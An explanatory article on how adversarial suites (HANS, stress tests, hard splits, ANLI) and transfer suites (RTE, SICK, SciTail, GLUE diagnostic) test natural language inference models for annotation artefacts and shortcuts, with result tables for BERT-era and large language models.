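# Adversarial and transfer test suites for natural language inference models: what each measures and when their results disagree

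## Natural language inference, shortcuts and the two kinds of test suite

In natural language inference (NLI), a system is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Older work calls the task recognising textual entailment. Researchers use it mainly to test language understanding. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, argued that it suits this purpose because the only hard part is representing the sentences' meaning well, which includes handling quantifiers, tense, pronouns and ambiguous words. From 2018 onwards, however, researchers showed that a model could score well on the standard datasets with much less understanding than that. They responded by developing new training methods, which they evaluated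 on two families of test sets whose results do not always agree.

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) illustrates all three labels with one premise, "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." The premise entails the hypothesis "There are at least three people on a loading dock." It is neutral toward "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family", which could be true or false. It contradicts "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks", since people who sell things take money for them.

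That last step depends on what "selling" means rather than on logical form, and NLI is usually like this. *Entailment* here is what ordinary readers would accept given the meanings of the words. In practice, a majority vote among annotators settles it, which *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls "entailment by democracy". The labels also depend on conventions that the sentences don't state. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific and another about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The two contradict each other if we assume they describe the same sinking, and are neutral if we don't. A model that has learned one convention will lose points on a dataset that follows the other, even if it reasons just as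 well.

### How crowdworkers wrote the training data

Two datasets supplied most of the training data in this field. The first is the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), which Bowman and colleagues published in 2015 with 570,152 sentence pairs. They hired about 2,500 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker saw the caption of a photograph, but not the photograph, and wrote three new captions: one that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The instructions gave the example of a caption about two dogs running through a field, for which a worker could write "There are animals outdoors" (true), that some puppies were running to catch a stick (possibly true), or that the pets were sitting on a couch (false). For about a tenth of the pairs, four other workers also chose a label. Counting the original writer's label,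 at least three of the five agreed in 98% of these cases, and all five in 58%.

Photo captions describe concrete scenes, so SNLI contains little about time, belief or possibility. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure on ten genres of American English, including fiction, government reports, travel guides and telephone conversations. The resulting dataset, MultiNLI (MNLI), has 433,000 pairs. Only five of the genres appear in the training set. The "matched" half of the test data comes from those five genres, and the "mismatched" half from the other five. The mismatched half differs from the training data in topic and style, but workers wrote its hypotheses under the same kind of instructions as the rest of MNLI.

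Those instructions cause the trouble. A worker has to invent sentences to fit given labels, many times over, so it is natural to fall back on recipes. The bamboo-stick hypotheses use three: replacing the particular people with a vague count, adding a purpose that the premise doesn't mention, and inserting "not". Gururangan and colleagues found the same habits across the data. In SNLI, entailed hypotheses tend to use generic words such as "animal" and "outdoors". Neutral ones add adjectives, superlatives and reasons, which also makes them longer. About half of all hypotheses of twelve words or more are neutral. Contradictions contain "nobody", "no" or "never", or mention sleeping, which rules out nearly any other activity. Workers may well have taken the recipes for "animals outdoors" and the added purpose from the worked example about dogs.

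Gururangan and colleagues named these patterns *annotation artefacts*. A word such as "not" predicts the label far more often in the dataset than its meaning would justify, though this doesn't make any individual label wrong. The hypothesis about the woman who takes no money for her sticks, for example, does contradict its premise. Artefacts are one kind of *shortcut*, the general term for a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a valid ground for the inference. (Many papers call it a bias or a heuristic.) Other shortcuts depend on how the premise and hypothesis relate. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, against 0.2% of neutral and contradicting ones, so a model can answer "entailment" whenever the overlap is complete and seldom be wrong.

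### What a hypothesis alone gives away

The standard way to expose an artefact is to train a classifier on the hypothesis alone. Without the premise, it cannot do inference in any ordinary sense, so any accuracy above the majority baseline (the accuracy of always giving the most frequent label, here about 35%) must come from the hypothesis. Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple classifier over words and word pairs, on hypotheses alone. It correctly labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set, 53.9% of matched MNLI and 52.3% of mismatched MNLI. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) independently reported similar figures for a small neural network, 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MNLI.

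A stronger classifier can predict more of the labels from the hypotheses alone. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, gave only the hypotheses to RoBERTa, a pretrained language model from 2019, and it reached 60.4% on mismatched MNLI, eight points above fastText. The older, lower figures are therefore better read as minimum estimates of how well the hypotheses predict the labels. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, again used a word-counting classifier and got 54.3% on matched MNLI, almost exactly the 2018 result. They use MNLI to test current large language models, and conclude that the benchmark still partly measures how its annotators wrote hypotheses.

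The classifier's 60.4% accuracy overstates the share of MNLI that artefacts can solve, since guessing alone gets about a third of the pairs right. If we assume, crudely, that the classifier either recognises the label or guesses the most frequent one, then it recognised about 39% of the pairs. Artefacts may not explain all of that 39%. Poliak and colleagues point out that a model may also use background knowledge. For example, a hypothesis that states a well-known fact of biology is likely to be "true" under any premise. They regard this as more defensible than exploiting a statistical irregularity, though still not in the spirit of the task.

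Writing hypotheses to fit a given label seems to be enough to produce artefacts, even without careless crowdworkers. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave SNLI's instructions to three language models (GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B), and the artefacts got worse. Hypothesis-only classifiers reached 86% to 96% accuracy on the machine-written pairs, against 72% on the human-written ones, and more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions described somebody "swimming in a pool". By contrast, on *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, two hypothesis-only models did worse than random guessing, though this rules out only the cues those models could pick up.

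None of this shows what a model does when it sees both sentences. Gururangan and colleagues inferred that such models rely heavily on artefacts. They split the test sets into "easy" pairs, which fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis, and "hard" pairs, which it had not. The strongest of the three full models they retrained scored 87.6% on the easy part of matched MNLI and 64.1% on the hard part, but hard pairs may also be hard for other reasons. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested reliance on the hypothesis more directly. They took pairs that a hypothesis-only model gets right and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. A model that ignored the premise would have kept its old answer, but theirs often changed its answer to fit the new premise. A later and broader study, *Measuring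 and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), found that full models may still rely on the hypothesis, depending on the task and the data. A hypothesis-only score therefore describes a dataset, and finding out whether a given model takes the shortcut requires testing that model on examples where the shortcut would change its answer.

### Two ways of testing for something better

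The ordinary test set contains few such examples, because the dataset's makers collected it in the same way as the training data and the same recipes went into both. Accuracy on held-out examples of this kind is called *in-distribution accuracy*. A model can label a contradiction correctly on this test set either by understanding it or by spotting the word "nobody". To distinguish between the two, researchers use *out-of-distribution* data, which comes from a different source or process, and they have taken two approaches.

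An *adversarial suite* consists of test sets built or selected so that a model relying on a named shortcut, or some particular existing model, gets them wrong. The hard subsets above were selected this way. The best-known set built this way is HANS, which *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced to target word overlap and two related shortcuts. A *transfer suite* consists of NLI test sets that other people made independently of the training data, without targeting any shortcut, and the model receives no further training on them. A transfer set can still contain shortcuts. When Poliak and colleagues trained their hypothesis-only model on SciTail, a set drawn from school science questions, it reached 66.6% against a majority baseline of 60.0%. On SICK, another common transfer set, it did no better than the baseline.

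An invented example shows how the two kinds of test suite can give conflicting results. Three imaginary models are given the premise "The nurse who thanked the pilot lives in Oslo" and three hypotheses. The first hypothesis reuses the premise's words and follows from it, like many entailed pairs in the training data. The second reuses the words but doesn't follow, as in an adversarial suite that tests for reliance on word overlap. The third follows but shares few words with the premise, like a pair that a transfer set might happen to contain.

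| What the model does | "The nurse thanked the pilot" (entailed) | "The pilot thanked the nurse" (not entailed) | "Somebody with a medical job lives in Norway" (entailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers "entailment" when the words overlap | right | wrong | wrong |
| Tracks who did what to whom, but knows little about words and places | right | right | wrong |
| Knows words and places, but ignores word order | right | wrong | right |

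All three models pass the in-distribution test. The second passes the adversarial test and fails the transfer test, and the third does the reverse, though neither reasons well. Results on a real transfer set would be even harder to interpret, because it would also contain pairs like "The nurse lives in Oslo", on which the first model's crude rule works.

*Debiasing* tries to move a model out of the first row by changing the training loss or the training data so that the model relies less on a shortcut, for instance by giving less weight to examples that the shortcut alone can solve. In *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019) tested two such methods on sets that target known shortcuts, including HANS and the hard subsets, and then on twelve other NLI datasets to see whether any benefit carried over.

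The 2020 study by Liu and colleagues gives the clearest side-by-side comparison. They trained ten models on MNLI and reported the scores in two blocks. The "Adversarial Test" block has seven columns, including HANS, hard subsets and several stress tests that add distracting words or spelling errors. The "Generalization Power Test" block has four: RTE, SICK, SciTail and the diagnostic set of GLUE, a collection of language-understanding benchmarks. The base version of BERT, the pretrained model they then tried to debias, averaged 72.4 on the first block and 58.0 on the second, and its accuracy on MNLI itself was 83.5. The second average needs some care because it combines three accuracies with a correlation coefficient, the diagnostic set's score. Liu and colleagues also call a set "adversarial" simply when models do worse on it than on in-domain data, which is a looser criterion than targeting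 a named shortcut.

Debiasing methods aim for *robust inference*, which means giving the right label because of what the sentences mean, across the kinds of sentence pair the task covers. If a method raises scores on the adversarial block but not on the transfer block, inference may still have become more robust. The transfer sets may contain few pairs on which the shortcut in question fails, or most of their pairs may require knowledge that no change to the training loss could supply. But the model may also have exchanged one crude rule for another, such as answering "not entailed" whenever the overlap looks suspicious, which gives the right label for the second hypothesis in the table. If only the transfer scores rise, the model may understand more kinds of sentence than before, or its answers may merely have shifted towards the labels that are more common in the transfer sets.

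## Adversarial suites: test sets built so that a known shortcut fails

HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) targets the crudest rule in the example about the nurse and the pilot, which is to answer "entailment" whenever the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis, in any order. McCoy and colleagues tested this rule, the *lexical overlap heuristic*, together with two narrower versions. The lexical overlap heuristic fails on "The doctor was paid by the actor", which doesn't entail "The doctor paid the actor". The *subsequence heuristic* applies only when the hypothesis is an unbroken string of words from the premise. It fails on "The doctor near the actor danced", which contains "the actor danced" but means that the doctor danced. The *constituent heuristic* applies only when that string is also a complete grammatical unit, such as a clause. It fails on "If the artist slept, the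 actor ran", which contains the clause "the artist slept" but leaves open whether the artist slept.

The rules are nested, since every constituent is a subsequence and every subsequence consists of overlapping words. To keep them separate in the test, McCoy and colleagues made sure that no hypothesis in the subsequence items is a constituent of its premise and no hypothesis in the lexical overlap items is a subsequence.

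### How HANS works

The HANS test items come from templates, which are sentence frames with gaps for nouns and verbs. Each of the three heuristics has five templates on which it gives the right label and five on which it gives the wrong one. Each of the 30 templates yields 1,000 items, for a total of 30,000, half of which are labeled entailment.

Sentences generated from templates can be implausible, which can let a model guess the label without using the premise. A model could reject "The book read the student" simply because books don't read. McCoy and colleagues therefore chose words that combine plausibly. Almost everyone mentioned in HANS is a doctor, lawyer, actor or similar, and any of them could help, see or advise any other. To avoid penalising a model for gaps in its vocabulary, they also used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in each construction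 that the templates require. For example, "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model could be expected to recognise this only if it had seen "believe" followed by a clause.

HANS has two labels where MNLI has three, because neutral and contradiction are hard to tell apart in its examples. If the judge helped the actor, the actor may also have helped the judge, which makes "The actor helped the judge" neutral. But most readers would take the premise to suggest that the actor didn't help the judge, which favors contradiction. McCoy and colleagues count either answer as "not entailed". A model picking among the three labels at random would therefore get a third of the entailed items right and two thirds of the others.

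They expected models to learn the three rules because the rules usually work on MNLI. Among its 392,702 training pairs, 2,158 have complete word overlap and the label "entailment", and 261 have complete overlap and another label. For subsequences the counts are 1,274 and 72, and for constituents 1,004 and 58. The overlap rule is right on 89% of the pairs it covers, and a model that always followed it there would get only about one training pair in 1,500 wrong. Of the 261 exceptions, 133 have a negation in the premise that is missing from the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model could handle them by learning another shortcut, which is to answer "contradiction" when a negation disappears.

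### The 2019 results

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI: one that ignores word order, one that processes the words in sequence (ESIM), one that uses a parse tree (SPINN), and BERT. The models behaved almost exactly as if they were following the three heuristics. All four scored between 93% and 100% on the entailed items for each heuristic. On the items that were not entailed, nine of the twelve scores were under 10%, and the highest was 16%.

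BERT's few successes came mostly from a handful of templates. It scored 39% on examples like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist", which does not entail "The actor saw the doctor". It scored 0% on subject-object swaps, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". A conditional sentence with "if" or "unless" entails neither of its clauses. BERT was right about half the time when the hypothesis was the clause after "if" or "unless", but never when it was the main clause.

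McCoy and colleagues think BERT can probably tell a subject from an object despite its errors, because earlier tests had found it good at making verbs agree with their subjects, which requires the same distinction. In their view, BERT had the grammatical information, but MNLI gave it too little reason to use it for inference. SPINN's slightly better scores on subsequences and constituents support this view, since they suggest that a model that starts from a parse tree could learn something from MNLI's few counterexamples.

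People also make mistakes on these items. Three linguists got 97% right, while crowdworkers got 76%, compared with 92% on MNLI in an earlier study. McCoy and colleagues calculated the 76% from 95 participants, after excluding 105 others who failed at least one control question. Some templates use sentences that are known to mislead readers, like "Before the actors presented the professors advised the manager". But people's accuracy was similar on the two halves of the test (75% on entailed items, 77% on the rest), so they weren't following the overlap rule.

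### What a HANS total can hide

A model scores 50% on HANS if it always answers "entailment", never does, or guesses. BERT's six scores average 55%, which alone would make it look slightly better than chance, but it was nearly perfect on one half of the test and nearly always wrong on the other.

Each template makes up a thirtieth of the test, so going from 0% to 100% on one template raises the total by 3.3 points. BERT scored 0% both on subject-object swaps and on passives like "The senators were helped by the managers" (which doesn't entail "The senators helped the managers"). Getting both constructions fully right, with no other change, would raise its total by 6.7 points. A reported gain of 7 points may therefore come from about two templates. It may equally come from a 14-point rise across all fifteen non-entailed templates, which would be a better sign that the model had stopped using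 the general rule. Some of the gain may also come from a general shift towards answering "not entailed", or from chance variation between training runs. Results by label help to separate these explanations, and results by template help much more, but many papers report only the total.

### Training on HANS-like data

If MNLI's lack of counterexamples causes the failure, adding counterexamples should fix it. McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 new pairs from HANS's templates, about 8% of the size of MNLI's training set, and made sure that none of them appeared in the test. BERT, trained on MNLI plus these pairs, scored 100% on all six parts of HANS, and its MNLI accuracy hardly changed (84.4%, from 84.1%). The model without word order reached only 26% on the non-entailed lexical overlap items, as expected, since it can't distinguish "The judge called the lawyer" from "The lawyer called the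 judge".

BERT could have got its 100% by memorising thirty sentence patterns. To find out, McCoy and colleagues ran five more experiments, each time leaving six templates out of the added data and testing the model on those six. Every template was left out once. Averaging their figures for BERT over all thirty gives the following:

| Training data | Entailed items | Items not entailed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
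| MNLI only | 98% | 12% | 55% |
| MNLI and all 30 templates | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MNLI and 24 templates, tested on the other six | 73% | 56% | 64% |

Training on the templates raised the total by 45 points, but by only about 9 when the tested template was missing from the training data. Accuracy on the entailed items fell because the model had learned to reject some sentences it used to accept correctly.

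In two experiments, a model retrained on only one kind of passive seems to have learned one answer for all passives. When the retraining data included non-entailed passives but no entailed ones, the model scored 0% on pairs like "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors", all of which plain BERT had got right. When the data included only entailed passives, the model scored 0% on the non-entailed ones. Something similar happened when both "because" and "unless" clauses were missing. Plain BERT had correctly accepted every "because" clause and wrongly accepted half of the "unless" clauses, while the retrained model rejected nearly all of both.

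This was a hard test because the training data often contained a template that resembled the missing one but had the opposite label. Some learning still carried over, with accuracy on subject-object swaps rising from 0% to 100% even though the added data contained no swaps. McCoy and colleagues also tested comparisons written by other researchers, in which two long noun phrases change places around "is not more nasty than" or a similar phrase. HANS contains no comparatives and uses different vocabulary. On the short sentences that were not entailed, the added data raised BERT's accuracy from 28% to 73%. On the long ones, accuracy rose only from 26% to 33%, perhaps because most HANS sentences are short.

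So the model learned some of the task, but also much that was specific to the test. A high HANS score means less when the training data resembles HANS, and the only way to tell how much less is to test on constructions that the training data lacks. More recently, *C2PO* (Feng, An and colleagues, 2025) reported HANS scores of 95.9% and 99.6% for two language models, but its training set was built partly from HANS.

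### HANS scores for large language models

BERT still fails in the same way when researchers retrain it on MNLI. In *Towards preserving word order importance through FORCED INVALIDATION*, Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023) report that it scored 0.6% on the non-entailed subsequence items and 2.7% on the constituent ones. *UNMASK* (2026) reports an overall score of 52.4% for BERT. Larger fine-tuned models do better. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) reports that DeBERTa-v3-Large, trained on SNLI, scored 71% on the constituent items.

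*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) has the most informative results for models that take instructions in a prompt. It sampled 3,000 items per heuristic and reported each label separately. The table shows the models' scores without worked examples in the prompt, next to BERT's from 2019. Each cell gives accuracy on the entailed items and then on the non-entailed items, and the last column averages the six figures in each row.

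| Model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (2019) | 95 / 16 | 99 / 4 | 98 / 16 | 55 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 99 / 42 | 100 / 6 | 96 / 1 | 57 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 67 / 41 | 62 / 54 | 78 / 35 | 56 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 70 / 84 | 59 / 58 | 68 / 40 | 63 |
| Mistral 7B | 54 / 96 | 58 / 74 | 49 / 76 | 68 |
| Gemini Pro | 81 / 98 | 89 / 49 | 78 / 47 | 74 |
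| GPT-4 | 97 / 100 | 96 / 74 | 97 / 80 | 90 |

The two Llama models have almost the same average as BERT. Like BERT, the 13B model labels nearly every item outside the lexical overlap category as entailment, while the 70B model makes many errors on both labels. Mistral leans towards non-entailment. GPT-4 was clearly not following the overlap rule, but it still labelled as entailment about a quarter of the subsequence items where the correct answer is non-entailment. For one such item, with the premise "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers", Gemini Pro's written reasoning was that the hypothesis, in which the professor does the recommending, merely restated the premise.

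All of these models date from 2023 or earlier and are far behind those of late 2026, so the table is best read as a record of how the error declined. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, tested the somewhat newer GPT-4o and got 82%, less than GPT-4's average here. Their prompt asked for "yes" or "no" instead of one of three labels, and such differences make it risky to compare HANS scores between papers. When they added a diagram of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, the score rose to 87%, but largely because the model answered "no" more often.

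Worked examples in the prompt change the results greatly, and their source matters. Yuan and colleagues took three from MNLI. With these in the prompt, Llama 2 70B accepted nearly every HANS item, and ChatGLM3-6B accepted every one, for a total of exactly 50%. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports a more controlled comparison on a 530-billion-parameter model. Accuracy rose substantially with the number of examples when they could come from the same template as the test item, but more examples tended to hurt when they had to come from other templates. This matches the withheld-template result, in a model whose weights did not change. The source of the examples may also help explain why Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, found the opposite of what Yuan and colleagues did. They drew their examples from each benchmark's own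 data, and base versions of Llama 3.1 and Mistral did badly on HANS without examples and much better with one or more. Base models may also need examples to learn the answer format.

### Stress tests: adding a phrase that changes nothing

HANS uses new sentences, but Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) mostly altered existing ones in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*. They first sorted the errors that one of the best models of the time made on MNLI. Word overlap accounted for 29% of the errors and negation for 13%, with smaller shares for antonyms, numbers, length and spelling. The researchers then wrote programs to generate many test items for each weakness.

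In three of the tests, Naik and colleagues added a statement that is always true to one sentence in each pair from MNLI's development set. This does not change what the sentence entails or what entails it, so the correct labels stay the same. The "word overlap" test adds "and true is true" to each hypothesis, the "negation" test adds "and false is not true" to each hypothesis, and the "length mismatch" test adds "and true is true" five times to each premise. Human annotators agreed with the label on 91% of the word overlap items and 85% of the length mismatch items, about as often as annotators agree on ordinary MNLI pairs, so the additions did not confuse people much.

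The added phrases sharply reduced the models' accuracy. The model whose errors Naik and colleagues had studied fell from 74.2% on the original pairs to 47.2% with "and true is true" (the word overlap test) and 39.5% with "and false is not true" (the negation test). Because the sentences are otherwise the same, the added phrase must have caused the drop, which is firmer evidence than a comparison between two different sets of sentences can give. It is less clear what about the phrase caused it. Despite the negation test's name, much of the loss seems to come from adding any strange ending, and "not" adds to it. The phrase without negation was enough to produce 27 of the 35 points lost on the negation test. Across the six models tested, between 50% and 86% of the loss on the negation test also appeared on the word overlap test.

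McCoy and colleagues point out that the extra words in the word overlap test *reduce* the overlap between the hypothesis and the premise. The test can therefore detect a model that fails to predict entailment when the overlap is low, but not one that predicts entailment for a false hypothesis because the overlap is high, which is what HANS is for. A model can improve on one test and not on the other, even though papers describe both as tests of lexical overlap.

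The antonym test is closer to HANS. It replaces one word of a sentence with its opposite ("I love the Cinderella story", "I hate the Cinderella story"), so the two sentences share almost all their words and the correct label is always "contradiction". Five of the six models scored below 20%. But a model could get full marks by answering "contradiction" whenever a single word differs. The number test uses sentences from algebra problems, and the model must judge, for example, whether 350 pounds of cement is less than 750. The spelling test introduces a typing error.

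By the end of 2019, RoBERTa had largely solved some of these tests but not others. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) measured its accuracy at about 80% on antonyms and 86% on misspelled sentences, but only 62% on negation. Negation was still difficult for GPT-4 when Yuan and colleagues tried a version of the test with more varied endings, such as "and green is not red". GPT-4's accuracy dropped from 85.6% on ordinary MNLI pairs to 54.3%, although it did best on HANS. A model that passes these tests is robust to a particular kind of irrelevant phrase, but it may still understand the rest of the sentence poorly.

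### Hard splits: keeping what a simple model gets wrong

A hard split consists of the pairs in an existing test set that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText to pick out such "hard" pairs, which make up about a third of SNLI's test set (a subset known as SNLI-Hard) and nearly half of MNLI's.

The classifier scores 0% on this remainder by construction, so a model that does well there cannot be relying on the same cues. Nie and colleagues found that RoBERTa, trained on SNLI, MNLI and a dataset of fact-checked claims, got 84.5% on SNLI-Hard, compared with 72.7% for the best earlier result they cite. Its accuracy on the full SNLI test set was 92.7%, so removing the easy pairs lowered its score by 8.2 points.

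The drop on a hard split is harder to interpret. Stress tests compare a sentence with an altered copy of itself, whereas a hard split compares two groups of sentences that differ in more than their artefacts. Pairs with debatable or mistaken labels tend to end up in the hard group because a classifier has little chance of predicting those labels, and pairs with unusual wording tend to end up there too. Some of the drop would therefore occur even in a model that did not use artefacts.

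The split also depends on the classifier. Given only the hypotheses, RoBERTa scores eight points higher than fastText on mismatched MNLI. If the two scores describe comparable pairs, the extra eight points must come from the 48% that fastText missed, so RoBERTa can solve at least 17% of the "hard" pairs without seeing a premise. A good score on a hard split therefore rules out the cues that the simple classifier found, but a stronger model might still use subtler ones.

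### ANLI: written by people to fool a model

With HANS, the stress tests and the hard splits, researchers decide in advance which weakness to look for. For Adversarial NLI (ANLI), Nie and colleagues left that choice to paid crowdworkers. Each worker received a short passage and a target label, and had to write a hypothesis that a trained model would label wrongly. The worker immediately saw the probability the model gave each label. If the model was right, the worker could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. If the model was wrong, the worker explained why, and two other people checked the label. If those two disagreed, a third person decided. Only errors that passed this check went into the test sets.

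In one item, a goose ran onto a rugby pitch and left as the crowd chanted its name. This entails the hypothesis that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name, but the model answered "neutral".

Nie and colleagues did this three times, with a stronger model or group of models each time. The first round used a large version of BERT trained on SNLI and MNLI. The second used a group of RoBERTa models also trained on the first round's data, and the third used a group trained on the second round's data as well. They picked a model from the group at random for each attempt, so that workers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single model. The third round also added news, fiction, debates and instructions to the Wikipedia passages of the first two. The share of attempts that produced a confirmed error fell from 18% in the first round to about 8% in the other two. The finished dataset has 162,865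 training pairs and 3,200 test pairs.

An ANLI score depends partly on which model the workers were trying to fool. BERT's 0% on the first round's test set is uninformative, because the set consists of examples BERT got wrong. RoBERTa, trained on the same data, scored 47.6% on that set. Workers wrote the second and third rounds against RoBERTa, and BERT scored higher on both, with about 29% on each compared with RoBERTa's 25% and 22%. On MNLI, RoBERTa was four points ahead. Ranking the two models by their scores on these ANLI rounds would mostly measure which one the workers had targeted.

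A failure on ANLI doesn't point to any one shortcut either. When the researchers sorted 500 items from each round by the reasoning they require, an average of 58% called for outside knowledge or added facts, and 27% involved numbers, so many of the errors may have come from missing knowledge. A success is also hard to interpret, because models can exploit artefacts in ANLI itself. After training on all the data, including ANLI, RoBERTa reached 48.9% and 44.4% on the last two rounds, while a version that saw only the hypotheses reached 46.3% and 42.8%. Hypothesis-only models trained on SNLI and MNLI alone scored at or below chance, so the procedure had neutralised the old artefacts, but ANLI's writers had evidently introduced new ones. In 2024 Madaan and colleagues found that even the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters and a few worked examples in the prompt, stayed below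 70% on the third round. Its score was still far above any that artefacts alone have produced so far, and the workers had not written their items to fool that model.

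## Transfer suites: RTE, SICK, SciTail and the GLUE diagnostic set

Unlike ANLI, which was written to fool models, the four common transfer sets were built for other purposes. Those purposes shaped the sentences, the labels and even what counts as entailment, so a model trained on MNLI faces differences in all three at once.

### Where the sentences and labels come from

RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment) is the oldest of the four. Dagan, Glickman and Magnini started it in 2005 as a series of competitions. A common test could serve search, question answering and summarisation, which all require a program to tell whether one text implies another. The sentences come from news and Wikipedia, according to *A Puzzle-Based Dataset for Natural Language Inference* (2021). Each hypothesis is labelled as either following from the text or not, as *SciNLI* (2022) notes. A hypothesis follows if someone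 reading the text would take it to be most likely true, so everyday background knowledge counts.

One RTE pair has the headline "No Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq Yet" as its premise and "Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq" as its hypothesis, which the premise does not entail. The hypothesis is an unbroken string of words from the premise, so the pair would fit among the subsequence items in HANS, although nobody chose it to test for a shortcut. Researchers usually score models on the 277 pairs in the development set of GLUE's version of RTE. Always answering "entailment" gets 52.7% of them right.

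Marelli, Menini and colleagues (2014, *A SICK cure for the evaluation of compositional distributional semantic models*) built SICK (Sentences Involving Compositional Knowledge) to test whether models that represent words as vectors could combine them into the meaning of a sentence. Names, idioms and facts about the world were a distraction from that purpose. *SemEval-2014 Task 1* (Marelli, Bentivogli and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team made the pairs. They started from 1,500 pairs of captions for photographs and short videos, simplified them, and rewrote each sentence in up to three ways. From "A sea turtle is hunting for fish" they made a sentence with a similar meaning (hunting for food), one with the opposite meaning (not hunting for fish), and one with much the same words but a different meaning ("A fish is hunting for a turtle in the sea"). They paired the originals with the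 rewritten sentences, and ten crowdworkers judged each pair.

SICK's sentence pairs, unlike MNLI's, were written before their labels were chosen, and the labels were decided by majority vote. The definition of entailment is stricter than RTE's, requiring that the second sentence cannot be false if the first is true. Of the 4,906 test pairs, 2,790 are neutral, 1,404 are entailments and 712 are contradictions. Marelli and colleagues report that always answering "neutral" scores 56.7%, though the counts in their table give 56.9%.

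Khot, Sabharwal and Clark (2018) wanted SciTail to use sentences that nobody had invented for an entailment test. They turned each multiple-choice science question and its correct answer into a statement, which became the hypothesis. For premises, they searched a large collection of web text for sentences that shared words with the question and answer. One hypothesis is that stems carry water to other parts of the plant through a system of tubes. A sentence about water moving through thin, hollow tubes in the xylem entails it, but an instruction to cut plant stems and insert them into tubing doesn't.

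Crowdworkers decided whether each web sentence fully supported the statement, partly supported it or was unrelated to it. Khot and colleagues labeled full support "entailment" and unrelated sentences "neutral". They dropped the partly supporting sentences and any pair on which fewer than four of the five workers agreed. They also abandoned a planned "contradiction" label because contradictions were rare in a pilot.

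The hypothesis in SciTail is always a correct answer to a science question, so only the premise decides the label. The test set has 842 entailed and 1,284 neutral pairs. A model that ignored the premise and relied on its own knowledge of science would label every pair "entailment" and score about 40%, while one that always answered "neutral" would score 60.4%. The two labels are almost equally common in the development set, where always answering "neutral" gets just under 50%, so it matters which set a paper reports.

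The GLUE diagnostic set is a hand-built test of which kinds of language a model can handle. It has about 1,100 pairs and uses all three labels, of which entailment is the most common at about 42%. In many pairs the two sentences differ by only a word or two, and each pair appears in both directions. For example, "I have never seen a hummingbird" entails "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying", but the reverse is neutral. Since each sentence serves once as premise and once as hypothesis, the hypothesis alone should give few cues to the label. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues, 2019) describes the set as carefully constructed to avoid such cues.

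The sets also differ in premise length. Khot and colleagues counted the words in each premise, leaving out common ones such as "the" and "of". The average was about 5 in SICK, 7 in SNLI, between 10 and 11 in SciTail, and between 15 and 18 in RTE-6, from the sixth RTE competition.

### Transfer scores against the majority baseline

Liu and colleagues trained ten models on MNLI. Four use older designs: InferSent, which turns each sentence into a vector separately; InferSent with word representations from ELMo, an early pretrained language model; DAM, which matches words between the two sentences; and ESIM. The other six are base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, another pretrained model. The first three columns below give accuracy. The last gives a correlation coefficient multiplied by 100. Giving the same answer every time scores 0, and answering every item correctly scores 100.

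| Model | RTE | SICK | SciTail | GLUE diagnostic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Always the most frequent label* | *52.7* | *56.7* | *60.4* | *0* |
| InferSent | 61.8 | 25.4 | 24.7 | 10.6 |
| InferSent with ELMo | 62.5 | 24.6 | 18.5 | 9.8 |
| DAM | 62.7 | 27.0 | 30.0 | 10.3 |
| ESIM | 66.2 | 25.1 | 27.5 | 11.3 |
| BERT base | 75.4 | 54.2 | 66.1 | 36.2 |
| BERT large | 77.6 | 55.5 | 68.3 | 39.4 |
| XLNet base | 78.0 | 55.8 | 66.7 | 39.2 |
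| XLNet large | 83.4 | 57.6 | 73.0 | 45.9 |
| RoBERTa base | 80.9 | 55.9 | 69.0 | 42.1 |
| RoBERTa large | 84.4 | 57.3 | 72.2 | 50.5 |

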